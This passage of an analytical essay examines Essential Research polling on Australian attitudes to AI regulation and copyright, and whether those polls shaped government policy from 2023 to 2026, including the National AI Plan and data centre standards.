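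This makes it hard for either side to use the poll as clear support. Ministers who wanted to cut red tape could cite the 29%, and supporters of an AI act could cite the 54%, but "more regulation" could also mean a stricter privacy law or the guardrails that the government had already proposed. The AI item was also part of a question about regulation in different areas, which the archive files under topics including housing, childcare, health care and social media. People may have rated AI partly by comparison with these areas, so the most useful result is how AI ranks among them.

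### Copyright

The August wave also included a question on AI and copyright law. AI companies train their models on large amounts of text, images and music, and Australian law generally requires permission to copy such work. The Productivity Commission had just raised the idea of an exception for text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large collections of material. In *NewsWrap Friday 8 August 2025*, Riley (2025) called copyright a central issue in the national debate on productivity and AI.

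According to the Essential Report technology page, Essential shows the answers only as charts and has not repeated the question. Two months later, in October, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled out the exception. The timing means the poll could have influenced the decision, but publishers, musicians and authors had campaigned hard against the exception, and the government had plenty of reasons to listen to them regardless of the poll.

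The debate continued after the decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia AI copyright fight*, reported that AI companies including Anthropic were offering billions of dollars of investment in data centres while seeking a copyright exemption, and that Labor was split. On 15 July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that training AI on Australian work without the artist's control was "theft". In *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026), AdNews reported this as a firm rejection of the companies' demands.

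By October, creators were worried again. *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (Creators' Rights Alliance, 2026) opposed an opt-out scheme, in which developers could use work unless its owner objected. *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (Information Age, 2026) reported that Labor was considering allowing training on local content. In a letter to Albanese, the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) objected to other options, including statutory licensing, where the law grants permission in return for payment, and extended collective licensing, where an organisation can license the work of creators who never joined it.

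The music industry used a different poll in this debate. ARIA's *Four in five Australians say don't change copyright laws for big tech* announced a survey of 1,524 adults by the polling company RedBridge. ARIA represents recording companies, which have a financial interest in the result. Laguilles (2026) reported in *Australians oppose copyright changes for AI training* that 78% wanted to keep the permission requirement and 9% wanted to change the law. Support for keeping it was at least 65% in every age, gender, income and education group.

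That lead is so large that no reasonable adjustment for wording would reverse it. But respondents were choosing between keeping the permission rule and removing it, so the result doesn't show how many people would accept a scheme that guaranteed artists payment but took away their right to refuse, which was one of the compromises under discussion.

Guardian Australia has an interest here too, because AI companies want to use news articles. The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026) lists The Guardian among the supporters of "Not theirs to take", a campaign against the carve-out. The campaign came more than a year after Essential's question, so it is not evidence that the question was slanted. Readers should still know about the newspaper's support for the campaign when it reports polling on copyright.

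### From the National AI Plan to the Office of AI

In late November 2025 the government announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced systems and advise on their risks. The National AI Plan, released on 2 December, dropped the mandatory guardrails and relied mainly on existing laws, which is close to the answer 40% of respondents chose in June 2023.

Essential Research next polled Australians on regulation in February 2026, asking whether they supported or opposed "increasing regulation of big tech and AI corporations". The five-point scale had a neutral middle but no "unsure" option. The question combined big tech and AI, and many respondents probably had Instagram or TikTok in mind, because Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s had taken effect two months earlier.

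Suppose, for example, that 70% of people want more regulation of big tech and 50% want more regulation of AI companies. If people say yes to the combined item only when they want both, support will be between 20% and 50%. If they say yes when they want either, it will be between 70% and 100%. At the extreme, the same opinions could produce 20% or 100% support.

The item also names only corporations. It doesn't cover a police force that uses facial recognition or an employer that uses a chatbot to reject job applicants.

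Policy changed direction again in July 2026, when Albanese announced an Office of AI and a national framework for large data centres in his speech. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026), operators would have to match their electricity consumption with an equal supply to the grid, and would face efficiency standards for both electricity and water. SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) reported criticism from inside Labor.

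A week after the speech, Essential Research began asking its questions about local data centres. The framework addresses two of the concerns listed, water supply and electricity prices, but the answers don't show whether people support the national rules. In the same wave, people rated the government's performance on "managing technology change and AI". A poor rating could come from someone who wants stricter rules or someone who thinks the rules are driving away investment.

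Since then the government's plans have become more specific. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, reports that it intends to legislate national AI standards in early 2027. A September consultation paper covers data centres of 30 megawatts or more and safety conditions for training the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, including a duty to report incidents. Separately, from 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to say in their privacy policies if they use computer programs to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect someone.

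Neely's title is a useful warning about the June 2023 answers. If the government imposes several narrow obligations but passes no AI act, people who wanted "new laws" could reasonably disagree about whether they got them.

### Why 56%, 48% and 54% are not a trend

The three best-known figures on support for regulation can't be compared over time because each comes from a different question, and two come from the same wave. A chart of them would show a meaningless fall and recovery in support.

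| Wave | Subject of the question | Result | What a supporter might want |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | A ban on high-risk AI | 56% support | To outlaw a few dangerous uses |
| June 2023 | New laws, enforcement or the market | 48% new laws | Legislation in preference to better enforcement |
| August 2025 | Regulation in different areas | 54% want more for AI | Stricter rules of any kind |

A respondent might want to ban AI that imitates real people but think that existing laws, if properly enforced, can deal with the rest. In 2023 she would have supported the ban and chosen enforcement. In 2025, if enforcement was still weak, she might have asked for more regulation. She would then count towards the 56% and the 54% but not the 48%, even though she hadn't changed her mind.

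Whether people want more regulation also depends on what regulation already exists. If Parliament passes the 2027 standards and the share who want more regulation then falls, people may be satisfied with the new rules rather than less worried about AI. Readers would therefore need to consider the laws in force at the time of each poll, even if the question's wording stayed the same.

Essential has repeated its questions on the opportunities and risks of AI and on the social media ban, but neither is about AI regulation. It had probably also asked the question rating government performance before, because that question's number, E1029, is lower than those of the data centre questions in the same wave, E1187 and E1188.

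### Did the poll influence policy?

The timing suggests that Essential usually followed the political agenda. Several waves came just after a major announcement or event.

| Policy event | Essential's fieldwork | Related questions |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion paper, 1 June 2023 | 7–11 June 2023 | Regulation; a ban on high-risk AI |
| Economic roundtable, 19–21 August 2025 | 20–26 August 2025 | Regulation; copyright |
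| National AI Plan, 2 December 2025 | 3–8 December 2025 | Optimism about the safe and fair introduction of AI |
| Albanese's speech, 15 July 2026 | 22–27 July 2026 | Local data centres; government performance |

The match between Essential's polls and AI announcements is strongest in June 2023, when Essential asked about the ban that Husic had just raised. It is weaker in December 2025 because Essential may have written the questions before the plan came out. AI announcements have also become so frequent that some will fall near a poll by chance.

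A poll on an issue already on the agenda can still influence later policy. Essential released its June 2023 results with more than a month left in the government's consultation, so anyone writing a submission could use them. In November 2025, the government announced the AI Safety Institute after Essential's fieldwork had closed but before it published its finding that 67% were concerned about self-aware AI, so the published result can't have prompted the announcement.

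Lewis's columns are the best-documented case of the poll being used to support one side. He argues that workers should have a say over how employers introduce AI, and quotes Lizzie O'Shea, a lawyer and digital rights campaigner, on the value of data. The columns are openly political. The results support his account of public worry better than they support his remedy, because someone who expects employers to use AI to cut costs might want a union agreement, better retraining or no government action at all.

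At the August roundtable, unions similarly wanted employers to reach agreements with staff before introducing AI. This overlap is weak evidence that the poll influenced them, because unions would want a say over new technology whatever the poll found.

Other groups have also commissioned polls, including ARIA's survey and the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), which Minderoo produced. The latter's summary reports that almost two-thirds of Australians believe AI is moving too fast. It also claims that "most say the risks outweigh the benefits", although the figure it gives is 46%. Commissioning a survey lets campaigners ask about the specific proposal in dispute and release the results when they need them. Essential's broad, occasional questions are less useful for that.

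The government's decisions are also weak evidence that the polls had influence. It did not introduce a general ban on high-risk AI after the 56% result, and it dropped the guardrails about three months after 54% supported more regulation. Its turn towards mandatory standards in 2026 is closer to what the majority wanted, but by then it was also dealing with a boom in data centres and a dispute over copyright. Polls like Essential's may have made ministers more cautious. Labor could also have learned about public opinion privately, including from Essential, which did research for the party at the 2025 election.

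A mention of the poll in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, or in an inquiry submission would show that someone found it useful in an argument. Politicians often cite polls that support what they had already decided to do, so showing that the poll changed policy would require stronger evidence, such as a cabinet paper or a minister's account of changing position because of the result.
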